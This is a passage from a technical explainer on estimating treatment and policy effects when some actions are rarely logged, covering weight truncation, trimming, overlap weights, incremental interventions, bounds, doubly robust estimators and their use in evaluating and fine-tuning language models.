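| Always C | 200 | 0.80 | 0.08 | −0.20 | −0.02 |

On the gains scale, the cap lowers C's estimate from 0.80 to 0.08, and the learner correctly picks B. When the log is scored as losses instead, the same cap makes C look almost perfect. Truncation therefore makes estimates conservative when outcomes are gains and too optimistic when they are losses.

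Medical researchers often divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, as Liu and colleagues do. This removes the dependence on the scale, but here it also removes the caution. All five records of C have the same weight, so the estimate is (4 × 20)/(5 × 20), which is 0.80 again. Capping then changes the result only when the weights differ between records.

Spreafico tested truncation on simulated patients, for whom the true effect of treatment is known. The first simulation follows an existing model of a Swiss study of people with HIV. It has 40 time points with a check-up at every fifth, and a patient who starts treatment stays on it. A low count of CD4 immune cells makes treatment more likely. To leave fewer untreated patients with low counts, Spreafico forced a chosen share of patients to start treatment whenever a check-up found their count below a threshold. Each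 setting used between 50 and 1,000 patients and 1,000 simulated data sets.

One setting had 500 patients and a threshold of 400 cells per microlitre, with 90% of patients forced to start treatment below it. The table gives the results for the coefficient for treatment's immediate effect on the log-odds of death. The true value of this coefficient is −1.5. The last column combines bias and random variation into a single measure of typical error.

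| Truncation | Average estimate | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.82 | −0.32 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 1–99 | −1.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 5–95 | −0.27 | 1.23 | 0.47 | 1.32 |

Light truncation reduced the typical error by about a third. Heavier truncation made the estimates more consistent but wrong. A coefficient of −1.5 means that treatment cuts the odds of death by 78%, while −0.27 means a cut of only 24%. The patients with the largest weights were often very ill people who had gone untreated, and they provide the main evidence of what happens without treatment. Capping their weights made the untreated group look healthier than it was. In the most severe settings, the estimated survival curves wrongly showed higher survival for patients who were never treated than for those who were always treated, and truncation made this error worse.

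Thin coverage may not be the only cause of the error, which persisted in larger samples. Spreafico treats the fitted propensity model as correct, but that model is a smooth curve in the CD4 count, while the simulated propensity jumps at a threshold. At the first visit, a patient just above the threshold has about a 50% chance of starting treatment, compared with about 95% for a patient just below it. A smooth logistic curve cannot reproduce that jump, so some of the bias probably comes from the model.

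The second simulation had five visits and allowed patients to stop treatment. For the effect of current treatment by the last time point, the typical error was 0.97 without truncation, 0.83 with 1–99 and 0.68 with 5–95. Heavy truncation also had the smallest error for the other five coefficients at that time, although it added bias to several of them. The best cap in one simulation was therefore the worst in the other. Spreafico recommends truncating lightly and repeating the analysis with several caps to see whether the conclusion changes.

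### Leaving patients out or counting them less

Trimming removes patients instead of limiting their weights. Under Crump and colleagues' 2009 rule, the analyst chooses a cut-off α and drops every patient whose estimated propensity is outside the range from α to 1 − α, whichever treatment they received. With α = 0.1, no remaining patient has a weight above 10. Liu and colleagues generally consider values between 0.05 and 0.2 but acknowledge there is no clear criterion for choosing among them.

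Stürmer and colleagues proposed a different rule in 2010. The analyst first drops patients whose propensities fall outside the range that both groups share. The analyst then drops the treated patients with the lowest propensities and the untreated patients with the highest, for instance the most extreme 10% of each group. These patients have the most surprising treatment status and the largest weights.

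Liu and colleagues put trimming and its alternatives into a common form. Each method estimates a weighted average of the treatment effect, in which h(x) determines how much patients with history x count:

weighted average effect = average of h(x) · effect(x) / average of h(x)

If h(x) is 1 for everyone, this is the ordinary average treatment effect. Crump's rule sets h(x) to 1 inside the range and 0 outside. Overlap weights use h(x) = e(x) · (1 − e(x)), which is largest for patients who had an even chance of either treatment and falls smoothly to zero as e(x) approaches 0 or 1.

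The overlap weight is h(x)/e(x) = 1 − e(x) for a treated patient and h(x)/(1 − e(x)) = e(x) for an untreated one, so no weight can exceed 1. A treated patient with a propensity of 0.01 would have an ordinary weight of 100 but has an overlap weight of 0.99. Patients with that propensity count about a twenty-fifth as much in the average as patients with an even chance of treatment. If the propensities come from a logistic regression, the weighted groups have exactly the same average for every characteristic in the model. Researchers don't have to choose a cut-off, but the estimand now describes a population in which most real patients count only partly. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) offers a range of options between the original population and this one.

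Liu and colleagues compared the methods in 1,000 simulated data sets of 2,000 patients each. When coverage was poor and the propensity model was correct, 95% confidence intervals for the ordinary average effect contained the true value less than 95% of the time, while intervals for the trimmed and overlap-weighted effects reached about 95%. When the propensity model was wrong, most methods missed that level. The simulation compared each method with the true value of its own estimand, so it did not measure how far that estimand was from the ordinary average effect.

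Li, Schuemie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies*, ran a much larger test on real records from four databases, covering 11.4 million patients who had started a first drug for high blood pressure. Each propensity model used about 12,000 patient characteristics. To measure how often each method errs, they chose 160 outcomes that neither drug in a comparison should affect, so any difference between the groups is an error. Testing nine methods on 12 drug comparisons and 160 outcomes in each database gave 69,120 estimates.

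Overlap weighting and weighting with Crump's rule had the lowest false-positive rates. Both also brought the groups within the 0.1 limit on every characteristic. One-to-one matching, which pairs each patient with a similar patient on the other drug, met that limit too. It had the smallest overall error in a comparison of metoprolol with lisinopril that Li and colleagues examined in detail. They recommend Crump's rule and one-to-one matching as defaults, though not for every study.

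Stürmer's rule had the highest false-positive rate in all four databases. In the metoprolol comparison, 16.9% of metoprolol users and 3.6% of lisinopril users had ischemic heart disease before any adjustment. After weighting with Stürmer's rule, the figures were 15.7% and 21.9%, so the imbalance had reversed. Li and colleagues attribute this to which patients the rule removes. When it removes treated patients with a low propensity, it keeps untreated patients with the same propensity, who then have no treated patients to be compared with. Crump's rule removes patients with that propensity from both groups. This may also explain why an earlier benchmark, which used Stürmer's rule, found weighting inferior to matching.

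Li and colleagues also used the 160 outcomes to recalibrate every method's p-values and confidence intervals. Most of the differences between methods then shrank, but Stürmer's rule still did worst.

The test shows which methods remove bias, but not how much the true effect changes when a method studies a different set of patients. If neither drug affects an outcome, the true effect is zero for every patient, however an analyst selects or weights them. Li and colleagues added outcomes with artificial effects, but they made these by shifting the estimates by a fixed amount, which again gives every patient the same effect.

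### Changing the treatment rule

The three-reply log contains only one kind of request, so there is no subgroup to trim, and the difficulty lies in what the new policy would do. Medical researchers facing a similar difficulty can keep all the patients and study a less drastic change in treatment. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* explains that positivity fails for an intervention that makes everybody attend services, because estimating its effect requires extrapolating beyond the data. A smaller change may not require this extrapolation.

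One approach is to consider only feasible rules, which assign a treatment to a patient only if its propensity for that patient is at least a threshold ε set by the analyst. Otherwise the rule assigns another treatment or leaves the decision to the doctor. "Give clot-dissolving treatment to every stroke patient" is not feasible, but "give it to every patient who arrives in time, and treat the others as before" may be. The estimand still covers all patients, but it is the effect of a different rule. When treatment continues over time, the analyst has to check feasibility at each visit, and *Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions* studies interventions that adapt in this way.

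A threshold of 0.05 rules out reply C and leaves A and B, so the learner picks B, the best reply. A threshold of 0.10 also rules out B, whose propensity is 0.095. The learner is then left with A and gives up seven percentage points needlessly, since the log has 95 records of B. The rule also ignores the size of the log. With 100,000 requests there would be about 500 records of C, enough to see that it is a poor reply, but a threshold of 0.05 would still exclude it. For a language model, a threshold would have to apply to kinds of responses, which somebody would have to define, because almost every exact text is too rare to pass.

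Incremental interventions don't need a threshold. Kennedy proposed them in 2019, and Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2023), in *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, build on them. The analyst asks what would happen if every patient's odds of treatment were δ times what they are now. The new probability of treatment is

q(x) = δ · e(x) / (δ · e(x) + 1 − e(x))

With δ = 2, a patient whose probability of treatment was 50% now has a probability of 67%, and one who had 1% now has about 2%. A patient who could never receive the treatment still can't, and one who always received it still does. The importance weights follow from dividing the new probabilities by the old ones:

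treated: δ / (δ · e(x) + 1 − e(x))    untreated: 1 / (δ · e(x) + 1 − e(x))

If δ is above 1, the first weight lies between 1 and δ and the second between 1/δ and 1, whatever the propensity. The estimate therefore doesn't require positivity, but it applies only to a shift in current practice, not to treating everyone or no one.

Suppose an assistant's developer may multiply the odds of one reply by 5, with the probabilities of the other two shrinking in proportion. For C, the probability rises from 0.5% to 0.025/1.02, or about 2.45%, so its weight is 4.9 instead of 200. The next table compares predictions from the log with what users would actually do for each choice.

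| Reply with five times the odds | New probability of that reply | Estimated acceptance rate | True acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.641 | 0.636 |
| A | 97.8% | 0.632 | 0.631 |
| B | 34.4% | 0.667 | 0.653 |
| C | 2.45% | 0.644 | 0.631 |

The log still makes C look better than it is, but a change this small benefits little from C's lucky record, and B comes out ahead. Choosing C anyway would lose about half a percentage point, whereas always giving C would lose 24. But choosing B gains only 1.8 of a possible 6.5 points.

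All of this protection comes from the limit on δ. As δ grows, the policy approaches always giving this reply, and the weight approaches 200. In this log, the estimate for C overtakes the estimate for B when δ is about 280.

That matters for Zhao and colleagues, who let an algorithm choose a separate factor δ(x) for each kind of patient to get the best predicted outcome. Their guarantees for estimating a policy's value assume that the factors stay bounded, but the policies in their experiments use an exponential function with no fixed upper limit. "Positivity-free" means that each policy's value can be worked out from enough data, but a search over many policies can still favor one that looks good only because of lucky records in a small log.

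In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, with 1,000 patients and 100 repetitions, the incremental policies did better than policies from three standard methods. Plain weighting still varied a lot from run to run, and versions that also used a model of the outcomes did best. The incremental policies again did better over 50 repetitions using records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals, where some patients had no chance of receiving one of the treatments. The outcomes in this second test had to be simulated, because nobody can observe what treatments the patients didn't receive would have done. The methods also searched different sets of policies, since the standard ones had to choose a fixed treatment for each patient while the incremental policies could give probabilities.

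### Bounds without positivity

Researchers can also keep the original question and accept a less precise answer. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) shows how to do this when outcomes lie between 0 and 1, such as whether a patient survives or a reply is accepted.

Choose a cut-off c. For patients whose propensity of treatment is at most c, treat the average outcome under treatment as unknown. Do the same for the average outcome under control when the propensity of treatment is at least 1 − c. Let ψ(c) be the treatment effect one gets by counting every unknown outcome as 0. The true effect is smallest if the unknown outcomes are 0 under treatment and 1 under control, and largest if they are the other way round. The bounds follow directly:

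lower bound = ψ(c) − share of patients with e(x) ≥ 1 − c

upper bound = ψ(c) + share of patients with e(x) ≤ c

The gap between the bounds equals the share of patients outside the overlap. If 5% of patients almost never receive the treatment, 3% almost always do, and ψ(c) is 0.10, the average effect for all patients lies between 0.07 and 0.15, so the treatment raises the average outcome even in the worst case.

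Older worst-case bounds also allow for unrecorded causes of treatment, and they always include zero. Susmann and colleagues can get narrower bounds because they assume the records contain all such causes. Their bounds are also too wide to be useful if many patients lie outside the overlap.

These bounds are for unlimited data, and a real sample adds uncertainty. A lower cut-off leaves fewer outcomes unknown but brings back large weights, so Susmann and colleagues compute intervals for many cut-offs and combine the tightest limits. Picking the tightest limits would normally make the final interval too narrow, so they first widen every interval slightly, from the usual 1.96 standard errors to about 2.1 when they tried 162 combinations of settings. In their simulations of rare but possible treatments, the final intervals were shorter than conventional ones and contained the true effect more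 often.

The same reasoning works for a policy. If C's propensity is below the cut-off, the log doesn't narrow the value of "always C", which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A policy that gives B 90% of the time and C 10% has a value between 0.66 and 0.76, apart from sampling error. Ranking policies by the lower bound puts "always B" first, at 0.74.

This fixes the main defect of truncation, because the lower bound assigns the worst possible outcome, instead of zero, to whatever is missing. If acceptances count as 0 and corrections as −1, the lower bound for "always C" becomes −1 and B still ranks higher. The lower bound also separates the two policies that tied in the first section. It is −0.7 for the bad policy and stays at −0.1 for the good one if that policy uses only logged actions.

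Assuming the worst for every missing outcome can be too pessimistic, since similar patients usually respond similarly. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) uses this similarity to bound the bias from trimming, under explicit assumptions about how far results from well-covered patients carry over to the others. If those assumptions are wrong, the bounds may be too.

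### The objection that trimming answers a different question

Susmann and colleagues object that a trimmed analysis no longer answers the original question. A health authority may want to know how a drug would affect everyone with a condition, but trimming limits the results to patients about whom doctors disagreed. Those patients can also be hard to describe when the propensity depends on many characteristics.

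In the comparison of the blood pressure drugs metoprolol and lisinopril, many metoprolol users with ischemic heart disease had no counterpart on lisinopril, so matching excluded them. This cut the share of metoprolol users with the disease from 16.9% to 9.0%. Li and colleagues write that matching estimates the effect on people who took the first drug, but the result here applies to a healthier group than the people who take metoprolol.

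Defenders of trimming reply that if some patients cannot receive a treatment, the data cannot answer the original question, and an estimate for everyone would rest partly on extrapolation, however precise it looked. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, argue that all the remedies give up some closeness to the original question to get an answer the data can support, and they ask researchers to make this choice systematically. Liu and colleagues advise choosing the main estimand to fit the scientific question, using medical knowledge to look for treatments that some patients cannot receive before checking the data, and reporting other estimands only as supplementary results. Otherwise, a researcher could try several populations and publish the most attractive effect.

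The reply is convincing for treatments that are impossible, though the bounds show that the data may still answer part of the original question. It is weaker for treatments that are merely rare, because the original question then has an answer. Trimming sacrifices that answer for precision, when a larger sample might have provided both. Li and colleagues suggest that the choice of estimand may matter little when the two groups overlap well, but then there is little need to trim. Liu and colleagues warn that when overlap is very poor, overlap weights can give an effect substantially different from the average for all patients.

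The objection matters less for someone choosing a policy, as long as the policy changes care only for patients the analysis covered. A hospital can adopt a new rule for patients inside the overlap and leave everyone else's care as it is. The log records how the other patients fare under current care, so the hospital can estimate the value of the whole plan without extreme weights. The evidence no longer supports the plan if the hospital extends the new rule to patients the analysis left out.

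## Can doubly robust estimation make up for missing data?

Susmann and colleagues' bounds leave the outcomes of rarely treated patients unknown, while a fitted outcome model predicts every outcome, including those of actions that nobody logged. Doubly robust estimation starts with the model's predictions and corrects them with weighted records from the log. If either the model or the propensities are right, the errors in the other cancel on average. But the correction is unreliable where the log has few records, and where it has none, the estimate is just the model's prediction.

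### A first guess and a correction

An outcome model r̂(x, a) predicts the average feedback for action a in situation x. The simplest way to evaluate a policy with it is to average its predictions for the actions the policy would take. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) call this the direct method in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*. They note that the model is fitted without regard to the target policy, so it may be accurate mainly for actions that matter little to that policy. In the three-reply log, 900 of the 1,000 records are of reply A, so a model can fit the log well while being badly wrong about C.

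The doubly robust estimator adds a second term. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) gives it in a form that also works for policies that choose at random:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ r̂(xᵢ, π) + w(xᵢ, aᵢ) · (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

Here r̂(x, π) = Σₐ π(a|x) · r̂(x, a) is the model's prediction averaged over the actions the policy might take. The bracket at the end is the residual, the feedback a person gave minus the feedback the model predicted. The importance weight w is the same as in plain weighting. Survey statisticians proposed an estimator of this form in the 1970s for surveys with response probabilities known from the design.

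Suppose an outcome model scores A at 0.63 and B at 0.74, their observed rates, and C at 0.55, perhaps because C resembles other replies that users often correct. For the policy "always C", the first guess is 0.55. The four accepted trials of C each have a residual of 0.45 and the corrected one has −0.55, for a total of 1.25. Multiplying this by the weight of 200 and dividing by 1,000 records gives a correction of 0.25, so the estimate is 0.80.

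That is again the observed rate, so the learner picks C again. Any other first guess would have given the same estimate, because the weights of C's five records add up to exactly 1,000 and the guess cancels out. The model's guess was closer to the true rate of 0.40 than the observed rate was, but the correction replaced it with the observed rate.

### Why one right model is enough

The case for the estimator rests on what happens on average over many logs. Take a policy that always chooses one action with true mean feedback r̄. Let Δ = r̂ − r̄ be the outcome model's error, p the action's true propensity and p̂ the propensity the analyst uses. A record of the action turns up with probability p and has weight 1/p̂, and its residual averages −Δ. The average estimate is therefore

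r̂ − (p/p̂) · Δ = r̄ + Δ · (1 − p/p̂)

The bias is Δ · δ, where δ = 1 − p/p̂ is the relative error in the propensity. With many kinds of situation, the bias is the average of this product over all of them. Dudík and colleagues prove this assuming the analyst fits both models on separate data. The product is zero if either factor is zero, so the analyst needs only one correct model in each situation, and which one is correct can vary between situations.

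By comparison, the direct method has a bias of Δ, and plain weighting has a bias of size r̄ · δ. For reply C, Δ is 0.15. If the log listed its propensity as 0.00625 instead of 0.005, δ would be 0.2. The direct method would then be off by 0.15 on average, plain weighting by 0.08 and the doubly robust estimate by 0.03.

The product can also make the estimate worse than the model's, because δ is never above 1 but has no lower limit. With a stored propensity of 0.0025, half the true one, δ is −1 and the doubly robust estimate is as far off as the model alone, in the other direction. With 0.001, δ is −4 and the average estimate for C is −0.20, which is impossible for an acceptance rate. Whenever the stored propensity is less than half the true one, the doubly robust estimate is further off on average than the model alone.

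### What a thin log can't correct

An estimator that is right on average can still be far off in the one log a developer has. For a single situation and correct propensities, the variance formula of Dudík and colleagues comes down to

variance = (1/n) · [ s²/p + Δ² · (1 − p)/p ]

where s² is the variance of people's feedback on the action. Plain weighting has the same formula with r̄² in place of Δ², so a decent outcome model helps. For "always C", the standard error falls from 0.28 with plain weighting to 0.23 with the model that scores C at 0.55. A perfect model would bring it down only to 0.22. What remains is the randomness in five users' reactions, which no model of the average can remove.

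This difficulty didn't arise in that paper's experiments. Dudík and colleagues turned nine classification data sets into logs by drawing one label uniformly at random for each example and revealing only whether it was correct. The direct method was badly biased, and the doubly robust estimates varied less than the weighted ones. But no data set had more than 26 labels, so no weight was above 26.

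When weights are larger, practitioners usually weaken the correction. They may cap the weights, as medical researchers do, use the model alone wherever the weight exceeds a limit (called switching), or shrink the weights smoothly, for instance by replacing w with λw/(w² + λ). With λ = 400, B's weight falls from 10.5 to 8.2 and C's from 200 to about 2. The table applies each method to "always C", first with the model above and then with one that scores C at 0.90.

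| Repair | Weight on C's records | Estimate if the model scores C at 0.55 | Estimate if the model scores C at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cap of 20 | 20 | 0.575 | 0.89 |
| Shrinkage, λ = 400 | 2 | 0.552 | 0.899 |
| Switch above 20 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

With the first model, every repair scores C well below B's 0.74, and the learner picks the best reply. Unlike a cap on plain weighting, these repairs give the same ranking whether the log records gains or losses, because they fill the gap with the model's estimate instead of zero.

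With the second model, the learner chooses C under every repair. In the bias formula, a cap of 20 has the same effect as a stored propensity of 0.05, so δ is 0.9 and 90% of the model's error remains. The repairs make the learner cautious about the log, but whether it is also cautious about C depends on the outcome model. Under the cap of 20, the learner chooses C whenever the model scores it above about 0.73.

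If the log has no trials of C, there are no residuals to weight, so each of the four estimates equals its model's guess. C would be missing by chance from about 37% of logs of 200 requests, leaving the first model's guess of 0.55 uncorrected. If C appeared once, the estimate would be 0 or 1, and if it appeared twice, it could be −0.55 or 1.45. These estimates average to the true 0.40 over many logs, but an evaluator has only one log.

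If the logging policy could not give C at all, p is zero, δ is 1 and the bias is the whole of Δ. The estimate is then correct only if the reward model is, and the log has no data on C to check that model against. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) makes this point about logs in general and proposes using each person's earlier records to get around the problem. For example, patients who arrive too late for clot-dissolving treatment never receive it. But some patients with the same medical history a month earlier did arrive in time, so the weights can be based on that history instead.

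This replaces one assumption with another. The outcome model may be wrong, but its error must be the same for everyone with the same earlier record and the same treatment, whatever their current condition. For the stroke patients, the model's error for the treatment would have to be the same for early and late arrivals. We can't check this from the log, because no late arrival received the treatment.

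### Two slightly wrong models

In most applications both models are somewhat wrong. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, tested that case with a simulated survey in which half the people respond and the true population average is 210. Responding corresponds to the logged action. Four hidden traits determine both who responds and what they would answer, but the analyst sees only distorted versions of the traits. The resulting models look trustworthy because their fitted values correlate at about 0.9 with those of the correct models, and in one sample the outcome model explains 81% of the variation in answers.

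The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) over 1,000 simulated surveys, along with the median error, which a few extreme results can't distort.

| Method | Typical error, 200 people | Typical error, 1,000 people | Median error, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome model alone | 3.26 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Weighting with wrong propensities | 8.35 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| Doubly robust, only propensities wrong | 2.48 | 1.49 | 0.80 |
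| Doubly robust, only outcome model wrong | 3.28 | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | 12.96 | 157.21 | 5.32 |

The third and fourth rows show the promised protection. In the last row, the doubly robust estimator does far worse than the outcome model it was supposed to improve, and a larger survey makes it even worse. Kang and Schafer trace the erratic results to a few enormous weights. This is the case in which δ has no lower limit, and a larger survey probably has a higher chance of including someone whose estimated propensity is much too small.

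They also tried gentler ways of combining the two models. Using the weights to fit the outcome model, instead of correcting it afterwards, reduced the typical error for 1,000 people to 3.33. Sorting people into five groups by propensity and adding the groups to the outcome model as predictors reduced it to 2.10. Neither method beat the wrong outcome model alone. They don't recommend dropping the people with the largest weights, because those respondents most resemble the people who didn't answer.

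A published reply, *Comment* (2008), objects that nobody had claimed doubly robust estimators always perform best when both models are moderately wrong. It agrees that an outcome model alone may be preferable when the weights vary widely. In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) still think propensities are useful for checking an outcome model, but doubt that the estimate has to use them as weights.

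The simulation does favour outcome models, because even its wrong one predicts well. Kang and Schafer describe an earlier simulation by Bang and Robins that disfavours them, with a wrong outcome model that predicts almost nothing and propensities that stay between 0.25 and 0.5. So the result depends on how bad each model is and how small the propensities get, and they get extremely small for whole responses from a language model.

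### Doubly robust preference optimization

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, adapt the estimator to comparisons. They estimate how often people would prefer a response from a new policy π to one from the policy that wrote the logged responses. They call the latter the reference policy, so in their method π_ref is also the logging policy. Each record holds a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and z, which is 1 if the person chose y₁ and 0 otherwise. A preference model ĝ(x, y, y′) predicts the probability that y beats y′. Each record then contributes

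ψ = ½ [ĝ(x, π, y₁) + ĝ(x, π, y₂)] + ½ [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] · (z − ĝ(x, y₁, y₂))

Here ĝ(x, π, y₁) is the average predicted chance that a response from π beats y₁, and w(y) = π(y|x)/π̂_ref(y|x), where π̂_ref is the analyst's version of the reference policy. The first part, the direct method, needs new responses from π but no new human judgments. The second part corrects the first. Suppose the preference model predicted a 60% chance that the person would choose y₁, and the person did, which leaves a residual of 0.4. If π is twice as likely as the reference policy to write y₁ and half as likely to write y₂, the correction is ½ × 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.3 in π's favour.

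The estimated win rate is the average of ψ over the log. As the log grows, this estimate approaches the true win rate if either ĝ or π̂_ref is right. The preference model doesn't have to be a Bradley-Terry model, so it can allow for people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But the proof of convergence also requires a fixed upper limit on the importance weights, which is a coverage condition.

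To train a policy, Xu and colleagues maximise the estimated win rate minus β · KL(π ‖ π̂_ref). They call this doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO) and prove that the trained policy's shortfall from the best available one is at most of the order of

β + √(v/n) + v/n + (error in π̂_ref) × (error in ĝ)

where v measures the complexity of the set of policies that training could choose from. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their corresponding bound for DPO contains the whole error in π̂_ref. The bound for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm for training against a reward model, contains the whole error in the reward model. DRPO's bound contains only the product of the two errors.

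This guarantee requires the coverage condition to hold for every policy in the set, not just one. In the proof, a factor that grows with the limit on the weights also multiplies the product of the errors. Weights can easily reach the thousands for a 100-token response, and at that size two small errors may still allow a large shortfall.

In their training runs, Xu and colleagues clip the weights to between 0.04 and 2.5 and set β to 0.04. Clipping keeps the variance down, but a response with a true weight of 200 gets one eightieth of its correction, so correct propensities no longer fully correct the preference model's errors for such a response. For thinly covered responses, the method relies on the preference model and the KL penalty, much as ordinary preference fine-tuning relies on a reward model and the same penalty. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that high variance may remain a problem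 when the new policy is far from the reference policy.

They tested the estimate itself on language models that complete film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. The wrong preference model gave random numbers between 0 and 1, and the wrong reference policy was the model before fine-tuning. These are the typical errors in the estimated win rate for a 7-billion-parameter model, calculated as the square roots of the published mean squared errors.

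| Models used | 500 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons | 3,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 |
| Wrong reference policy | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| Both wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.214 |

Having one correct model clearly helps. But when the preference model is wrong, the error hardly falls after 1,000 comparisons, though in theory it should shrink towards zero. This is probably because Xu and colleagues capped the weights at 100 in this test, which leaves part of the preference model's error in place however many comparisons there are.

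In the training experiments, GPT-4o mini judged the results. On summaries of Reddit posts, DRPO won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons with seven variants of DPO. The highest rate was against identity preference optimization (IPO), which has the same win-rate objective but no protection against a wrong reference policy. On a dialogue task, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry model beat PPO 57% of the time and did about as well as DPO. A version with a more general preference model did best.

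These are good results, but they don't show how much the correction contributed. DRPO also generates new responses during training and scores them with the preference model, which DPO doesn't do, so some of its advantage over DPO and its variants may come from those extra responses.

### Evaluating language models from old logs

Developers can also use doubly robust estimates to decide which system to run. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, study systems that generate N responses to a prompt and return the one that a scoring model rates highest. With a larger N, the system finds higher-scoring responses, but also more responses that exploit any flaws in the scorer. The developer wants to choose N using a log with one response and one human or automatic rating per prompt.

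The propensity of a whole response is often unavailable, because many companies give access to a model's outputs but not to its probabilities. Best-of-N selection makes it unnecessary. Let F be the share of the model's responses to a prompt that score lower than the logged one. The logged response wins if all N − 1 competitors score lower, which has probability Fᴺ⁻¹, and it could be any of the N candidates. Leaving ties aside, its importance weight is

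w = N · Fᴺ⁻¹

The developer can estimate this by generating more responses and scoring them. The weights are then right on average by construction, so the doubly robust estimate has no bias even if the outcome model is poor.

Coverage is still a problem. At N = 256, a logged response that outscores 99% of the others has a weight of about 20, while one in the middle of the ranking has a weight near zero. The average squared weight is N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2, so 3,973 prompts should give an effective sample size of about 31 at N = 256. In tests on school mathematics problems, Schweisthal and colleagues measured about 25.

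They compared plain weighting with the doubly robust estimator under two rules for choosing N. One rule takes the N with the highest estimated accuracy. The other subtracts a margin of error from each estimated improvement over N = 1 before choosing, and stays at 1 if nothing positive remains. The table shows how often the choice was harmful, meaning that it made the system less accurate than a single response would. Both rows use a weak scoring model called OASST, and each figure comes from 100 simulated logs.

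| Language model | Weighting, highest estimate | Doubly robust, highest estimate | Weighting, margin subtracted | Doubly robust, margin subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77% | 73% | 1% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44% | 53% | 0% | 12% |

The doubly robust estimator gave little protection by itself, and with the margin added it left more harm than plain weighting did, because its margins were too small. At N = 256, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy in only 75–90% of logs, compared with 92–95% for weighting. An outcome model makes most residuals small, but with about 25 effective prompts a log may miss the few large ones, making the estimate look more certain than it is. When Schweisthal and colleagues allowed N to go up to 512, harm from the doubly robust choice with the margin rose to 33% for Qwen and 24% for Llama, while weighting stayed at 1% and 0%.

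Plain weighting was safer partly because its wide margins often limited it to small values of N. With a better scoring model, neither method did harm, and the doubly robust method gained more. For one small model, Gemma-2-2B, the doubly robust method raised accuracy by 20.6 percentage points out of a possible 23.7, and weighting raised it by 16.2. For Qwen, the doubly robust method gained 2.2 points out of a possible 3.1, and weighting gained 0.4.

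As in Kang and Schafer's survey, the outcome model alone had the smallest typical error at N = 256 in all six combinations of language model and scorer. But its confidence intervals never contained the true accuracy, so they were not a usable guide to how far off its estimates might be.

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) drops the probability ratio. The method starts with human-rated responses from an old model and unrated responses from a new one. Automatic judges, a group of small language models, score both sets. If the new model's responses are very unlikely under the old one, most logs contain almost no responses with a sizeable weight. Xiang and colleagues prove that the usual correction is then close to zero with high probability, and occasionally enormous.

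Their alternative turns each prompt and response into a point in space, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one set of points onto another, then chooses the weights on the old responses. The weights only have to be non-negative and add up to 1, so in the simplest version each new response passes its share to the nearest old one. The estimate is

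average judge score of the new responses + Σᵢ wᵢ · (human ratingᵢ − judge scoreᵢ)

with the sum running over the old responses. The estimate is consistent if the judges are accurate. It is also consistent if the old responses surround the new ones in this space and the judges make similar errors on similar texts. Suppose the judges overrate an entirely new reply D and the nearest logged reply is A. If they overrate A by the same amount, the correction works. If they are right about A, it does nothing, and D keeps its inflated score.

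On human comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena, the method estimated models' win rates with an average error of 0.049 for GPT-4 and 0.010 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the same judges, the ordinary doubly robust estimator had errors of 0.088 and 0.065. We can learn little from this comparison about how the ordinary estimator would perform with correct propensities, because it had to use weights guessed by a classifier. Its errors also fell to 0.023 and 0.006 when Xiang and colleagues represented texts by simple word statistics, so much of its disadvantage came from the representation.

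The new method needs many ratings if responses differ in many ways. One term in its error bound shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of rated responses and d is the number of dimensions along which the old responses effectively vary. With d = 10, halving that term takes 1,024 times as many ratings.

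## What changes when a policy is chosen by a lower confidence bound?

Choosing the policy with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus its margin of error, is known as pessimism. A policy that relies on actions with little logged data has a large margin, so it is chosen only if its estimate is still the highest after that margin is subtracted. Pessimism doesn't make the estimates for those actions more accurate. In best-of-N tests by Schweisthal and colleagues, subtracting a margin of error from each estimated improvement prevented a far larger number of harmful choices than doubly robust estimation did.

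### The rule and its proof

Let V̂(π) be the estimated value of a policy and m(π) its margin of error. The rule is:

choose the policy π̂ that maximises V̂(π) − m(π)

The margins have to hold for all candidate policies at once. This means that, with a high probability such as 95%, no candidate's estimate is further from its true value than its margin. When that is the case, three steps compare the chosen policy π̂ with any other candidate π:

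V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − m(π̂), because the margin holds for π̂

V̂(π̂) − m(π̂) ≥ V̂(π) − m(π), because π̂ has the highest lower bound

V̂(π) − m(π) ≥ V(π) − 2m(π), because the margin holds for π

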